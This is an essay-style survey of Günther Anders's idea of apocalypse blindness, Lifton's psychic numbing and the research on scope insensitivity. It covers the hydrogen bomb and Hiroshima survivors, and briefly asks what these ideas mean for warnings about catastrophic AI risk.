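# Apocalypse blindness, psychic numbing and scope insensitivity: why very large catastrophes fail to move people, and what this means for communicating AI risk

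## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Apocalypse blindness, psychic numbing and scope insensitivity are terms from philosophy, psychology and economics for what looks like much the same failure, that people's response to a catastrophe does not grow in proportion to its size. A person can grieve for years over one death in the family, yet take in a news report of a hundred thousand deaths mostly as a number, which could be ten times larger without changing the rest of their day.

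In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), the German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one human being and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, whereas destroying a hundred thousand "causes no difficulties whatsoever". His example concerns people who kill, while most of the later research concerns people who hear about deaths and could give money or support a policy. Feeling nothing removes a restraint on a pilot's own action, but for a newspaper reader it removes a motive to help. Anders assumed that one weakness lay behind both cases, and experiments on donors cannot settle whether he was right.

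His own term, apocalypse blindness, describes the extreme case, an inability to grasp, fear or respond to an end of humanity that humans themselves have made possible. Psychologists use "psychic numbing" to mean reduced feeling in the face of mass death. Scope insensitivity is a broader term for stated values that hardly change when the size of a good or harm changes greatly. In a survey retold by the Prindle Institute (2022), people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000.

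### Günther Anders and the hydrogen bomb

Anders was the son of William Stern, the psychologist now remembered mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient. He did his doctorate under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the close description of lived experience), and also studied with Husserl's pupil Martin Heidegger. While working as a journalist in Berlin, he changed his surname from Stern to Anders, German for "different". In *Appetite for destruction*, Van Munster and Sylvest (2019) repeat, with some reserve, the story that an editor had told him to call himself something different. He married the philosopher Hannah Arendt in 1929, fled the Nazis to Paris in 1933 and reached the United States in 1936. There he worked for the Office of War Information, at the New School for Social Research and in a Hollywood costume factory. He later conceded that he could not have worked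 out his philosophy of technology without the Hollywood job.

Anders settled in Vienna in 1950 and published the first volume of his main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, in 1956. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, describes it as four seemingly unrelated essays: on the shame that people feel before their own machines, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and on blindness to the threat of nuclear annihilation. Anders told the philosopher Herbert Marcuse that the book was "cobbled together", as Pollman reports in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*. She also notes that he could write about the atomic bomb only after some time, because his imagination and thinking had gone "on strike" before the enormity of the events, so he counted himself among those affected by the blindness he described. English readers had only extracts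 until the University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's full translation of the volume, which Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) dates to December 2025. From the late 1950s Anders also campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1958 he visited Hiroshima and took part in a world conference against nuclear weapons in Tokyo. He also exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, one of the American pilots who took part in the Hiroshima mission.

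The bomb he had in mind in 1956 was the hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb. The Hiroshima bomb released energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms, and designers can add more fusion fuel with no obvious upper limit. President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950. Two months later, the American critic Irving Howe complained that people were arguing over whether to build the H-bomb as if the A-bomb had become "normal", which he found nauseating as well as curious (Howe, 1950). In March 1954 the United States exploded a device at Bikini Atoll with roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat far outside the danger zone. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

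*Dissent* printed an English version of Anders's argument the following spring. *Reflections on the H Bomb* divided history into three periods according to what one could truthfully say about death: at first, that all men are mortal; after the extermination camps, that all men are exterminable; and since the bomb, that mankind as a whole is exterminable. A person could no longer count on a human world that would outlast him and remember him. Anders concluded that generals and politicians were wrong to treat the bomb as a means, because no end they might pursue with it could survive its full use. He wanted to know how the society Howe had objected to managed to live with such weapons.

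### Thresholds, affect and replication

Much of what follows uses terms from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to sensations. An absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, such as a sound just loud enough to hear. A difference threshold is the smallest change a person can notice. In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the difference threshold grows with the stimulus already present. If someone holding 100 grams needs 2 more grams to feel a change, the same person holding a kilogram needs about 20 more.

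Gustav Fechner turned this observation into a formula in 1860. Count each just-noticeable step as one unit of sensation. Since every step multiplies the stimulus by the same factor, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

S = c · log(I / I₀)

Here I is the strength of the stimulus, I₀ the absolute threshold and c a constant. Each further increase of the same size therefore adds less sensation than the last, while increases by the same ratio add the same amount. Applying a formula for weights and sounds to deaths is a large assumption, but it shows what a numbed response might look like. The 90 additional deaths between 10 and 100 would add as much feeling as the 90,000 between 10,000 and 100,000.

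Fechner's curve flattens but never stops rising. With one death as the starting point, the death of all eight billion people now alive would register only about twice as strongly as the death of a hundred thousand. Anders made the stronger claim that beyond some size a stimulus produces no response at all. He called such a stimulus supraliminal, by analogy with subliminal stimuli, which are too small to produce one. He also wrote in the *Dissent* essay that deaths cannot really be added, because each is unique in kind. A psychologist who plots concern against the number of victims disagrees with him there, although Anders himself counted from one to ten to a hundred thousand when it suited his argument.

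The second idea is affect, the psychologists' term for a quick feeling that something is good or bad, which comes before deliberate weighing. The word "tumour" triggers it in most people, as does a photograph of a smiling child. The American psychologist Paul Slovic, whose work dominates the later research, argues in brief that large numbers evoke too little affect to move people. Anders wrote about weightier states, including mourning, remorse, dread and a sense of responsibility. Experimenters can ask participants to rate their sympathy, or can count the dollars they give away, but neither measures remorse. This limits how far such experiments could confirm or refute Anders.

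Replication means running a study again with new participants, and preferably different researchers, to see whether the result holds. One positive result is weak evidence. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, the probability that at least one of them gets a significant result is about 64 percent. If only that laboratory publishes, readers see what looks like a discovery. During the 2010s, large teams repeated many well-known psychology experiments, and a good share of the effects shrank or vanished. Several of the best-known findings about compassion and numbers predate those replications. Anders's claims have a different weakness, because he offered no data. They rest on his observations of himself and his contemporaries,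 and he never said what observation would count against them.

### Who wrote when, and who read whom

Anders set out his position in about four years, starting with the book and the *Dissent* essay in 1956 and the *Commandments* in 1957. In February 1959 he taught a two-day seminar in Berlin on the moral problems of the atomic age. When the students asked for something to discuss, he left them numbered theses, which he published in 1960. *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), a Spanish edition, traces this history and dates the English translation, by his wife Charlotte Zelka, to 1962.

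That same year the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began to interview survivors in Hiroshima. According to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, an article on Cold War psychology and the bombings, he was struck that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study in the seventeen years since 1945. His book *Death in Life* won a National Book Award in 1969, and his work introduced psychology to the idea of psychic numbing, which he understood as a defence. Economists, meanwhile, had been using surveys to find out what people would pay for things without a market price, such as clean lakes or wildlife. In the 1980s critics of the method began to point out that the answers scarcely depended on how many lakes or animals were at stake. In 1997 Slovic and three colleagues published their first study of what they called psychophysical numbing. Writers on AI risk took up scope insensitivity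 in the 2000s, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the bird survey to argue that people misjudge threats to all of humanity.

No evidence has come to light that any of these people took the idea from Anders. Grelz argues that Anders's 1956 book anticipated the idea of global responsibility in Karl Jaspers and Hans Jonas, and may have influenced both philosophers, but nobody seems to have made a comparable case for Lifton, Slovic or the economists. Slovic opened his essay on genocide, *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, with the philosopher Jonathan Glover rather than Anders. Glover had written that it was too late to stop the technology of mass killing and time to turn to the psychology. Anders had said something similar in 1957, when he warned that the knowledge of how to make the bomb would remain even if people dismantled every bomb.

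Language alone does not explain why Lifton seems not to have cited Anders. The Anders website that the historian Harold Marcuse keeps at UC Santa Barbara lists the *Dissent* essay among the texts available in English in the 1950s and 1960s, along with a 1961 volume of Anders's correspondence with Eatherly. Lifton was working on Hiroshima in those years and could easily have come across them. A citation may yet turn up, but it would be harder to show that Lifton drew on Anders's ideas.

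If the literatures did grow up separately, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but they had common sources, which weakens it. Anders and Lifton both started from Hiroshima. The terms "supraliminal" and "psychophysical" both come from the nineteenth-century study of sensation, and anyone who knew that work could easily think of concern as having a limited range, as the senses do.

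Links between the psychologists and the people who study threats to humanity's survival are easier to document. Slovic has lectured on numbing at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), a post on Arithmetic of Compassion's website, applied his findings to such threats. Slovic and the physicist Herbert Lin (2020) also applied the psychology of risk to nuclear weapons, Anders's original subject.

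### Catastrophic AI risk and four disagreements

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Commentators on Anders have begun to discuss AI. Dawsey, for example, asks whether technologies such as AI outpace humanity's moral and imaginative capacities, as Anders said the bomb had.

Apocalypse blindness is harder to identify with AI than with the hydrogen bomb. In 1956 few people doubted that a hydrogen bomb would work as its makers promised, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what much smaller weapons could do. Informed people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, what form it would take and whether it can happen at all. A listener who stays calm about AI may therefore be numb, or may have weighed the warning and found it unconvincing. Only the numb listener has apocalypse blindness, but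 the two look the same to an observer.

Which account of numbing is right matters to anyone who has to give such a warning, and the accounts conflict on four points. One is how feeling changes as the number of victims grows. It may level off, as Anders held, keep rising by ever smaller amounts, as on Fechner's curve, or fall, so that two victims arouse less feeling than one. Quoting a higher death toll gains a campaigner nothing if feeling levels off and does harm if it falls.

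The cause is just as uncertain. Anders blamed people's fixed capacity to feel, but also the modern workplace, where each specialist sees only his own task and leaves the bomb to politicians and soldiers. Lifton thought that people shut down their feelings to protect themselves. These explanations call for different remedies, because someone who is unable to feel more needs different help from someone who is afraid to.

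Another question is whether people can enlarge their response to very large catastrophes. Anders demanded that they try, through repeated exercises of the imagination, but admitted that the limit might be fixed. Slovic and his son Scott, in the material for their Cambridge lecture, recommend stories that turn "numbness into poignancy", which works around the limit without raising it.

The last point is fear, on which Anders was perhaps boldest. In the theses he told his readers to frighten their neighbours as they frightened themselves. He wanted a fear that would drive people into the streets, not under the bed, and he assumed a speaker could produce the first effect without the second. Psychologists who study fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, have tested that assumption.

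## Anders: a catastrophe too large to feel, and exercises for the imagination

Anders told his readers to frighten their neighbours because he thought that hardly anyone was frightened. He gave his fullest explanation in *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit* (1956), "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", the essay of some seventy pages that closes the first volume of his main work. *Dissent* printed only ten pages in English. These pages cover the limits of feeling and the plea for moral imagination but leave out his discussions of guilt, powerlessness and the belief in progress, so American readers in 1956 got a simpler theory than the one he held.

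Anders warned his German readers that he would exaggerate. He thought people played the bomb down so consistently that a plain description would mislead, so he proposed to overstate by about as much as everyone else understated. His numbers are therefore not measurements, and finding someone who wept for ten victims would not refute his claim that a person can weep for one but not for ten. His broader claim, that feeling gives out long before the power to kill does, can still be true or false.

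### What people can make and what they can feel

Anders uses the term "Promethean gap" for the difference in capacity between human faculties. He holds that making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility each work only up to a certain scale. The name refers to Prometheus, who stole fire for humankind in Greek myth and here represents people as makers. Anders gives the example of a large city. People can plan its destruction and carry it out with weapons they have built, but they can imagine the result only vaguely, as smoke, blood and rubble. When they think of the city as gone, the amount they can feel or take responsibility for is tiny even compared with what they can imagine.

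The faculties also differ in elasticity, meaning how far they can grow. Making and thinking expand at will, imagination stretches much less, and feeling seems almost rigid. If making grows and feeling does not, the gap between them widens with every improvement in weapons, even if nobody becomes more callous. Anders thought this difference in elasticity explained why scholars had written histories of deeds and ideas but none of feelings, which changed so slowly that people took them for a fixed part of nature. Historians have since developed a field devoted to the emotions, so the contrast is less stark than he supposed.

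Anders wrote in *Dissent* that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence. "A city full of dead people remains a mere word to us," he added. In the same essay he wrote that a person can mourn or repent of one murder but not a million.

These claims differ slightly. The remark about mourning suggests a ceiling, so that the most a person can feel about any number of murders is what they feel about one. With a hundred victims, the total feeling would stay the same and the feeling per victim would fall to a hundredth. But under a ceiling, the man who bombs a city would have as much scruple as the man who commits one murder, and Anders says the bomber has none. Anders also says that inhibitions, fears and regrets are inversely proportional to the size of the deed, which means that the total itself has to fall. He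 moves between the two claims without noting the difference.

Anders wanted someone to map the limits of feeling in a "Critique of Pure Feeling", modelled on Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which tried to establish what reason can know and where it overreaches. He thought people had learned from Kant that reason has limits but still treated the heart as boundless. His critique would trace how far the emotions reach, without judging anyone morally. He called the modern person an "inverted Faust". Goethe's Faust suffered because his longings were boundless but his knowledge and power were finite, whereas people now know more and make more than they can feel.

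Anders expected readers to object that he was only describing the familiar difference between abstract thought, which ranges widely, and perception, which is limited to what is in front of us. He answered that destroying a city is not abstract thought and imagining its destruction is not perception. He granted that unequal faculties are normal and probably useful, since each has its own job, but thought trouble starts when they differ so much that they no longer deal with the same object. He tells of an interviewer who asked a bomber pilot what he had been thinking about on his flight. The pilot said he couldn't get the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator out of his head. Anders gives no name or date, and did not know whether the man was cynical or naive.

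Claude Eatherly, the Hiroshima airman Anders corresponded with, is a harder case for him. When Anders first wrote to him in 1959, Eatherly was in a psychiatric hospital, trying to get out so that he could warn the public about nuclear weapons. Anders considered Eatherly a victim of his own mission. If Eatherly's distress was remorse, as Anders believed, then at least one participant felt a great deal about Hiroshima, though it made him ill.

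For anyone who issues warnings, the most important gap is between knowing and comprehending. Anders accepted that people knew what a nuclear war would do, but he thought their knowledge was closer to ignorance than to comprehension, and that this was as true of generals and presidents as of infantrymen and miners. Giving them more facts would add to their knowledge without closing the gap. He suspected that some people insist they already know so that they won't have to learn more. This is close to an explanation based on self-protection, which Lifton later made central to his work, but Anders mentions it only in passing.

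### The supraliminal

In the eleventh of the *Theses for the Atomic Age*, Anders turned the diagnosis into a claim about behaviour. Psychologists had overlooked the supraliminal stimulus, he said, and it fails to set off even the brake on a person's own actions. (Psychologists now use "supraliminal" for any stimulus strong enough for a person to notice consciously, which is almost the reverse of what he meant.)

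A person about to do harm may stop because they picture the result, recoil from it, and feel in advance that they will have to answer for it. If the result is too large to picture, they neither recoil nor feel responsible, so they go ahead. Anders concluded that this brake weakens as the effect grows, and that doing away with a hundred thousand people by pressing a button is incomparably easier than killing one. In the *Dissent* essay he remarked that people would sooner shake hands with a man who had dropped a bomb that killed that many than with a murderer, and he called the bomber's state an "infernal innocence".

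The button example compares killing one person face to face with killing a hundred thousand by pressing a button far away, so it changes both the number of victims and the killer's distance from them. Isolating the effect of the number would require comparing a button that kills one person with a button that kills a hundred thousand, and Anders never separated the two factors.

Anders explained the Nazi exterminations in the same way. In his view, people could carry them out because their monstrous scale exceeded the moral imagination of those who took part. A large share of the killing does not fit this explanation. German SS and police units shot well over a million Jews, often at close range, and the gunmen saw their victims one after another, so their lack of inhibition did not come from being unable to picture a death.

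The comparison with the senses has a weakness too. In a footnote to the *Dissent* essay, Anders says that people can produce vibrations the human ear cannot hear, and can likewise perform actions that lie outside the range of moral perception. His example concerns pitch, but the supraliminal is supposed to be a stimulus that is too large, so loudness looks like the closer parallel. A sound that grows louder never becomes inaudible. It starts to hurt and eventually damages the ear, which would suggest that a large enough catastrophe is unbearable to think about. Anders needs concern to behave like pitch, with a range beyond which nothing registers.

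Anders also used the word for events too large for history. His afternoon nap of three years ago, for example, is too slight for historians to record. If Atlantis really sank, its sinking was too large to be an event in its people's history, because it ended that history. A nuclear war might do the same to everyone's history. Anders concludes in the *Theses* that the end of humanity is harder to imagine than the death of someone we love. When a loved one dies, the world in which we miss them is still there, but to imagine the end of humanity we have to think away that world as well. On this argument extinction is hard to grasp for a reason that has little to do with the number of deaths, because even someone who could feel the full weight of seven billion deaths would still have to imagine that nobody was left to mourn them.

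### Work, powerlessness and belief in progress

Anders believed that people in the 1950s were unusually calm about the bomb, which limits built into human nature cannot explain. He claimed that anyone who looked for real fear of the bomb in Vienna, Paris, London or New York would find almost none, less than a flu epidemic would cause. Talk of anxiety had become a literary fashion and had spread to advertisements for sleeping pills, but he thought few people were speaking out of fear. He acknowledged the alarm among scientists and the organised mass protests against nuclear weapons, but replied that the protests did not prove that millions were expecting the end. It is hard to see what evidence short of a panic would have satisfied him. He blamed the calm partly on timing, because the bomb appeared in 1945, just when millions of people could go to bed for the first time in years without dreading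 the police or an air raid.

Division of labour was a more lasting cause. So many people take so many steps between the decision to build a bomb and its explosion that nobody has done it, though everyone has contributed. Each specialist counts as conscientious if he performs his own step well. Anders quotes a saying from Molussia, an imaginary country in one of his novels, that dirt shared among a thousand is clean. An organisation seems to be in good moral order simply because it runs smoothly. Anders added that the computing machines planners were starting to consult can weigh only finite gains against finite losses. They therefore have to treat the end of humanity as one more finite loss that a large enough gain could outweigh, so the people who consult them have accepted that humanity is expendable before anybody fires a weapon.

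Anders's point about work went well beyond a complaint about specialisation. He noticed that defendants in the postwar trials for crimes against humanity were often bewildered or indignant at being treated as persons who had to answer for what they had done. They had only joined in, and they had learned in factories and offices to regard that as good conduct. He called this way of acting "medial", meaning neither fully active nor fully passive. He insisted that he was excusing nobody, and pointed out that he owed his own survival to chance. In the theses, he argued that people had come to treat every action as mere work, which they thought untainted by its purpose, and now had to learn to treat all work as action.

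Some of the links Anders draws between the workplace and blindness to the apocalypse are weak. He argues that a worker on an assembly line never finishes a product and stops only when the siren sounds, so he has no real relation to the future and cannot conceive that it might end. But the same man may be saving for a house or worrying about his son's schooling. Anders replies that securing one's future by working is not the same as living towards a goal. That is true, but it doesn't show that such a man can't imagine a war.

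His argument about powerlessness is better. He held that people stop taking in what they have no chance of influencing, whether because of the division of labour, property ownership, censorship or political force. He applied this to whether ordinary Germans had known about the camps. He thought tens of thousands probably had, but they never took it in because doing anything about it was out of the question from the start, so they went on living as if they did not know. This explains their calm without appealing to the size of the catastrophe. It also predicts that people will ignore a small evil they cannot influence and respond to a large one they can.

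Among the historical causes, Anders placed the belief in progress first. People who hold this belief think that history gets better automatically and without end, and that anything bad has only not improved yet and is already on its way into the past. Their view leaves no room for a bad end, since they think nothing is finally bad and nothing ends. Many people in the 1950s no longer believed in progress, but Anders thought the belief still shaped their attitude to the future. Even the revolutionaries of the twentieth century, who did expect history to reach a goal, looked forward to a kingdom and forgot about the judgement that was supposed to precede it. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders also argued that communist visions of history had never broken free of Christian teaching about the last things.

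Anders thought that any generation before the eighteenth century would have been better prepared for the bomb than his own. In his view, the expectation of judgement and hell had taught people a fear greater than anything dictatorship or bombing later produced, and much closer to the fear that the bomb called for. He did not want to revive the belief in hell. But the comparison fits poorly with his main thesis that feeling is almost rigid by nature, because people could then hardly have had an enormous capacity for dread and lost it when their ideas changed. Perhaps they feared only their own torment, in which case the example isn't evidence about feeling for millions of others. Or perhaps feeling is more elastic than he allowed, which would make his exercises more likely to work. Even so, Christians learned to fear hell together, from sermons and pictures over many centuries, while Anders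 proposed exercises for one person alone.

### Who "we" are

Anders repeatedly writes that "we" have built what "we" cannot imagine. A Marxist can object that this "we" obscures who was responsible. Particular governments ordered the bombs, particular firms and laboratories built them, and most of the population had no say. If the problem is a failing all humans share, nobody in particular is to blame, and the natural response is for everyone to work on their feelings while the owners of the weapons carry on as before.

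His English texts gave ample grounds for the objection. In a passage from the *Commandments*, reproduced on the website Aphelis, he says that those who control the apocalypse "too are 'we'" and that their incompetence is "certainly not their fault". He blames the growing distance between what people can do and what they can imagine, for which he says no one is responsible. In a footnote in *Dissent*, he wrote of a situation in which even those who commit no crime become indirect perpetrators.

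Anders replies in one of the sections of the German essay missing from *Dissent*. He says it would be senseless to claim that most people had wanted, planned or made the bomb. He thinks the claim would also be dangerous, because talk of the "suicide of humanity" gives the people who do control the bomb a splendid alibi, under which nobody is actually guilty and everybody is a potential accomplice. Some people really are guilty, but he says the question of guilt begins only now, because nobody knew before what the bomb means. From now on, anyone, including a potential victim, who fails to open the eyes of those who do not see becomes guilty too. The editors of the Spanish edition of the theses read this as two separate responsibilities, one for manufacturing the apocalypse and the other for failing to stop the manufacturers.

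Anders also argued that the administrators of industry have a motive for silencing warnings about the bomb, because a successful warning against one product would set a precedent for warnings against others. He said this is why they call the people who give such warnings traitors. In the theses he attacked Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor. In April 1957 eighteen leading nuclear physicists had publicly opposed the Adenauer government's plans for tactical nuclear weapons, and Adenauer told them that they were not competent in such matters. Anders replied that a chancellor who treats the possible end of humanity as a special field, reserved for people of a certain rank, proves his own moral incompetence. He said that citizens in a democracy have a duty to meddle in this matter.

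This answers the charge that he blamed everybody equally, though he did not always keep to his own rule. In the same theses he warns of "collective suicide", the kind of phrase he had called an alibi. His position can be made consistent if we blame the powerful for ignoring those who try to cure their blindness, and not for the blindness itself. A Marxist would still ask how people with so little imagination gained so much power, and Anders has no theory of that.

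Anders's argument about powerlessness supports the critic's case more than his own. If people cannot take in what they have no means of changing, they need a share in the decision before they need a better imagination, and exercises alone will achieve little. Anders did not draw this conclusion, although his remarks on democracy come near it. He thought Marxists had missed something too. Their term "reification" describes how an economic system reduces people to things, but he argued that products had also taken over the power to act, and that the bomb blackmailed the whole world merely by existing. Despite these differences, the American socialist magazine Against the Current (2026) warmly welcomed the new translation of his "radical, complex, and pessimistic critique of modern technology".

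### Stretching exercises

Anders wrote that the decisive moral task was to train the moral imagination until it matched the size of what people could make and destroy. He proposed "moral stretching exercises", deliberate attempts to push imagination and feeling past their usual limits. He admired the poet Rainer Maria Rilke for writing about love as something a person may or may not achieve. Rilke had other concerns, but Anders took from him the idea that feeling can be a task.

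Anders did not know whether people could enlarge their capacity to feel. He wrote that it might be fixed, in which case the situation is hopeless. But he argued that a moralist may not simply accept this, because the assumption might rest on laziness or an untested theory of feeling. Even someone who thinks success very unlikely has to make the attempt, at least on himself, because only a real experiment can decide. There is some sense in this, since people can't learn how much they can lift by reflection alone either. But Anders never said how many failures would settle the matter, or how a person could tell whether their feeling had grown or they were only more upset. He also lacked the experiments needed to determine whether feeling can be enlarged.

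Anders says he can give no concrete instructions for the exercises and cannot describe what happens in them, because it cannot be communicated. He can describe only the moment before they begin, when a person recites to himself the thing he has so far neither imagined nor felt. The person calls out to his sluggish imagination and lazy feeling as if they were people on the far side of a gulf, and tries to make them listen. Each person has to find out alone what follows, if anything does. Anders admits that this sounds like religion, and he does not object to comparing the exercises with the techniques by which mystics try to transform themselves. But mystics seek access to something beyond the world, while his exercises concern an object that people made and keep in storage.

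Anders came closest to a routine the following year, in the *Commandments*. He wrote "your first thought after awakening be: 'Atom'", and the second should be that the possible apocalypse is our own work. This turns the recitation he had described into a daily habit. As with all daily recitations, people soon repeat the words without thinking about them.

A second exercise concerns time. Anders observed that in 1956 everyone counted the year 1967 as the future, but nobody could regard the people of the year 2500 as their great-grandchildren. Those people seemed to live in a fog, and those of the year 10,000 seemed as remote as people of 10,000 BC. Yet radioactive fallout, or the end of the human world, would reach them as surely as it reached the living. Anders wrote that people throw further than they can see. He thought they must learn to look at this wider stretch of time as their own,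 the way someone on a mountain looks out over a landscape. He did not ask them to foresee particular events.

Anders himself compared his proposal to "human engineering", the effort to adapt human beings to the demands of machines, which he had attacked earlier in the same book as a violent overtaxing of human nature. He was now asking people to stretch their nature by force of will, and he conceded that this demand was violent too and that the likeness was striking. He replied that the attacker's weapons determine the defender's and that he saw no other way. But he thought the purpose was different, because human engineering changes people to fit the world of devices, whereas he wanted people to catch up with that world and bring it back under control. His verb, *einholen*, means both to catch up with something and to haul it in.

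Anders's argument relies heavily on the pun. Catching up with the bomb in feeling does not guarantee hauling it in. Someone who could bear the thought of a destroyed city every morning might become a tireless opponent of nuclear weapons, but might also get used to the thought and become better fitted to life in a world that contains such weapons, which is close to the aim of human engineering.

### The courage to fear

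In the theses, Anders turns his general demand for imagination into a demand for fear. He means more by imagining than psychologists do, because he holds that to fear the end of the world is to imagine it concretely. Someone whose imagination is too small for the danger therefore fears too little. He dismissed the phrase "age of anxiety" as a tool of those who did not want anybody to be truly frightened, and turned Franklin Roosevelt's "freedom from fear" into a freedom to fear. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes the English wording of the *Commandments*, in which readers must force themselves to produce "that amount of fear that corresponds to the magnitude of the apocalyptic danger". It describes the fear he wanted as rational and a guide to action, and contrasts him with his contemporary Theodor Adorno, who still allowed himself glimpses of utopia.

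Anders wanted people to feel a kind of fear that differs from ordinary fright in three ways. It is a fearless fear, because people who feel it do not mind being mocked as cowards. It is rousing, because it sends them out to protest instead of into hiding. And it is loving, because they fear for the whole world and future generations, and only incidentally for themselves.

Each mark rules out a common reaction, but the marks only describe the fear Anders hoped for, not how to bring it about. He had written in *Dissent* that a fear equal to the danger "should paralyze us or keep us in a continual state of alarm". By 1959 he wanted a fear that large to move people to act, but he never explained why it would no longer paralyse them.

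His audience may explain some of his confidence. According to Pollmann's *The Second Death*, the Students' Committee against Nuclear Armament had invited him to Berlin while the protests that the Social Democrats had begun as a "Campaign against Atomic Death" were continuing outside parliament. He regarded himself as the protesters' intellectual mentor. The students who asked him for something to discuss were already alarmed and had a committee to join, so a frightening speech gave them a reason to go on with what they were doing. But Anders told them to frighten their neighbours, and a neighbour who had never thought about the bomb and belonged to no group had no such activity to continue.

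Anders expected the effort to fail repeatedly, and possibly to make no progress. In the fourteenth thesis he argues that failure is still useful. Each time people try and fail to feel the size of what they might cause, they learn that it is beyond their grasp, and this should warn them against starting anything else whose effects exceed their capacity to fear.

This second remedy does not require our capacity to feel to grow. It resembles the imperative at the end of the theses, that people should own and use only products whose effects they could take responsibility for as if they were their own actions. The rule makes good sense for nuclear weapons, but taken literally it would rule out too much. Nobody can feel the size of a vaccination campaign that saves ten million children, and it would be absurd to give up the campaign for that reason. Anders was thinking of annihilation, where a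 mistake could not be put right, and the rule is usable only if it is restricted to such cases.

### Noah mourns the dead of tomorrow

Anders came closest to showing the exercises at work in a short story, "Die beweinte Zukunft" ("The Mourned Future"). He wrote it in the early 1960s and was still reading it aloud on camera in 1987, at 85. In the story, Noah has warned of the flood many times, and nobody has listened. So he stops warning, puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man who has lost his wife or child may do, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many people have died, and that they are the dead. When they ask when this happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." The day after tomorrow the flood will be in the past and nobody will be left to mourn for anyone, so he has come to mourn for them today. He goes home, and that evening a carpenter comes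 and offers to help build an ark, so that what Noah has said may become false. A roofer then joins them for the same reason.

Noah takes grief at the size his listeners know, for one member of the family, and applies it to people who are still standing in front of him, without giving figures or describing the water. He also widens his sense of time, as Anders asked people to do, by treating a future death as one that has already occurred. The worst feature of such an end is that it leaves no mourners, and Noah makes up for this by mourning in advance. He wants to be wrong, as Anders did when he finished the theses by saying that he had written them to keep them from coming true and that nothing is more terrible than to be right.

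The Noah story is an incomplete example of the stretching exercises, because nothing in it suggests that Noah's own feeling has grown. He puts on a performance because his warnings have failed, and it works on his neighbours, so the story illustrates the command to frighten them better than the command to enlarge oneself. The performance brings him only two helpers from a whole city, and since the story is invented, even that success is not evidence that the method works. The story also depends on an ark, and a nuclear war might leave no such refuge. In his 1956 essay, Anders had written that higher powers spared a Noah or a Lot in every earlier catastrophe, but that nobody should count on such mercy from human beings who had acquired the same power. The carpenter's real counterpart was therefore someone who joined the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons before anyone used them.

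## Lifton: numbing as a defence

Anders wrote mostly about people who had never been near an atomic explosion, whereas Lifton (1926–2025) began with survivors of one. He explained their numbness as a defence, and later extended that explanation to nearly everybody else.

### Closing-off in Hiroshima

Lifton was in Japan to study its young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. *Nuclear Minds* (Zwigenberg, 2023) quotes Lifton's recollection that he and his wife left the museum "anxious, fearful and depressed". Soon afterwards he met Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist at Hiroshima University. Kubo told him that survivors seemed calm, much like anyone else, even when they talked about bomb tests, but that certain stimuli set off great anxiety. Lifton found the conversation unsatisfying, but it persuaded him to stay. Kubo's remark already contains much of Lifton's later view that numbing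 is a defence, since people who had simply run out of feeling would not react so strongly to a reminder.

American military teams had surveyed the survivors in 1945, and Kubo and others had done so in the 1950s, so Lifton was not quite right to think that nobody had studied them properly. But as Zwigenberg shows, those researchers were interested in morale, civil defence, physical injury or the survivors' opinions about peace, and hardly ever in lasting mental damage.

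In Partisan Review (1970), Lifton described interviewing 75 survivors over six months. He chose about half at random from an official list and the others because they had been active for years in atomic bomb problems. People in the second group had practice describing their experience, so the interviews cannot show how common any reaction was in the city. Lifton also had no comparison group from a city destroyed by conventional bombs. His interviews show how an encounter with mass death affects people, but they provide little evidence on whether a larger number of deaths has a greater effect.

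In *Death in Life* (1968), Lifton reported that many survivors knew people were dying around them but very quickly stopped feeling it. He called this "psychic closing-off", and used "psychic numbing" for the more lasting state. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb fell, later recalled being stunned by feelings she couldn't tell apart or express, according to *Life after the atomic bomb*.

In a passage that the critic Alvarez (1970) quotes, Lifton describes two ways that closing-off protects a person. It is partly denial, on the reasoning that if I feel nothing, then death is not taking place. It also keeps survivors from feeling completely helpless before the force that has invaded their world. Lifton called it a reversible form of symbolic death, which a person undergoes to avoid a permanent physical or psychic death.

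Lifton noticed a milder version in himself. The first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within days the same horrors affected him less, and he thought he needed that distance to do the work. The psychiatrist Alexander Leighton, who led the American survey team in 1945, had a similar experience. *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* describes him as first angry and then numb, and quotes his image of shutting a nameless something into a box within a box while it kept pushing against the lid.

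Lifton thought that closing-off did harm when it outlasted the emergency. Some survivors remained listless and despairing for years, and he linked this to their guilt at having survived when others died. Their tiredness had other possible causes, including radiation, poverty and discrimination. Zwigenberg reports that in 1967 twelve medical and social scientists protested that the lack of research on "A-bomb fatigue" gave the impression that it was merely psychological. They thought a psychological explanation belittled the illness, which helps to explain why *Death in Life* had a mostly hostile reception in Japan.

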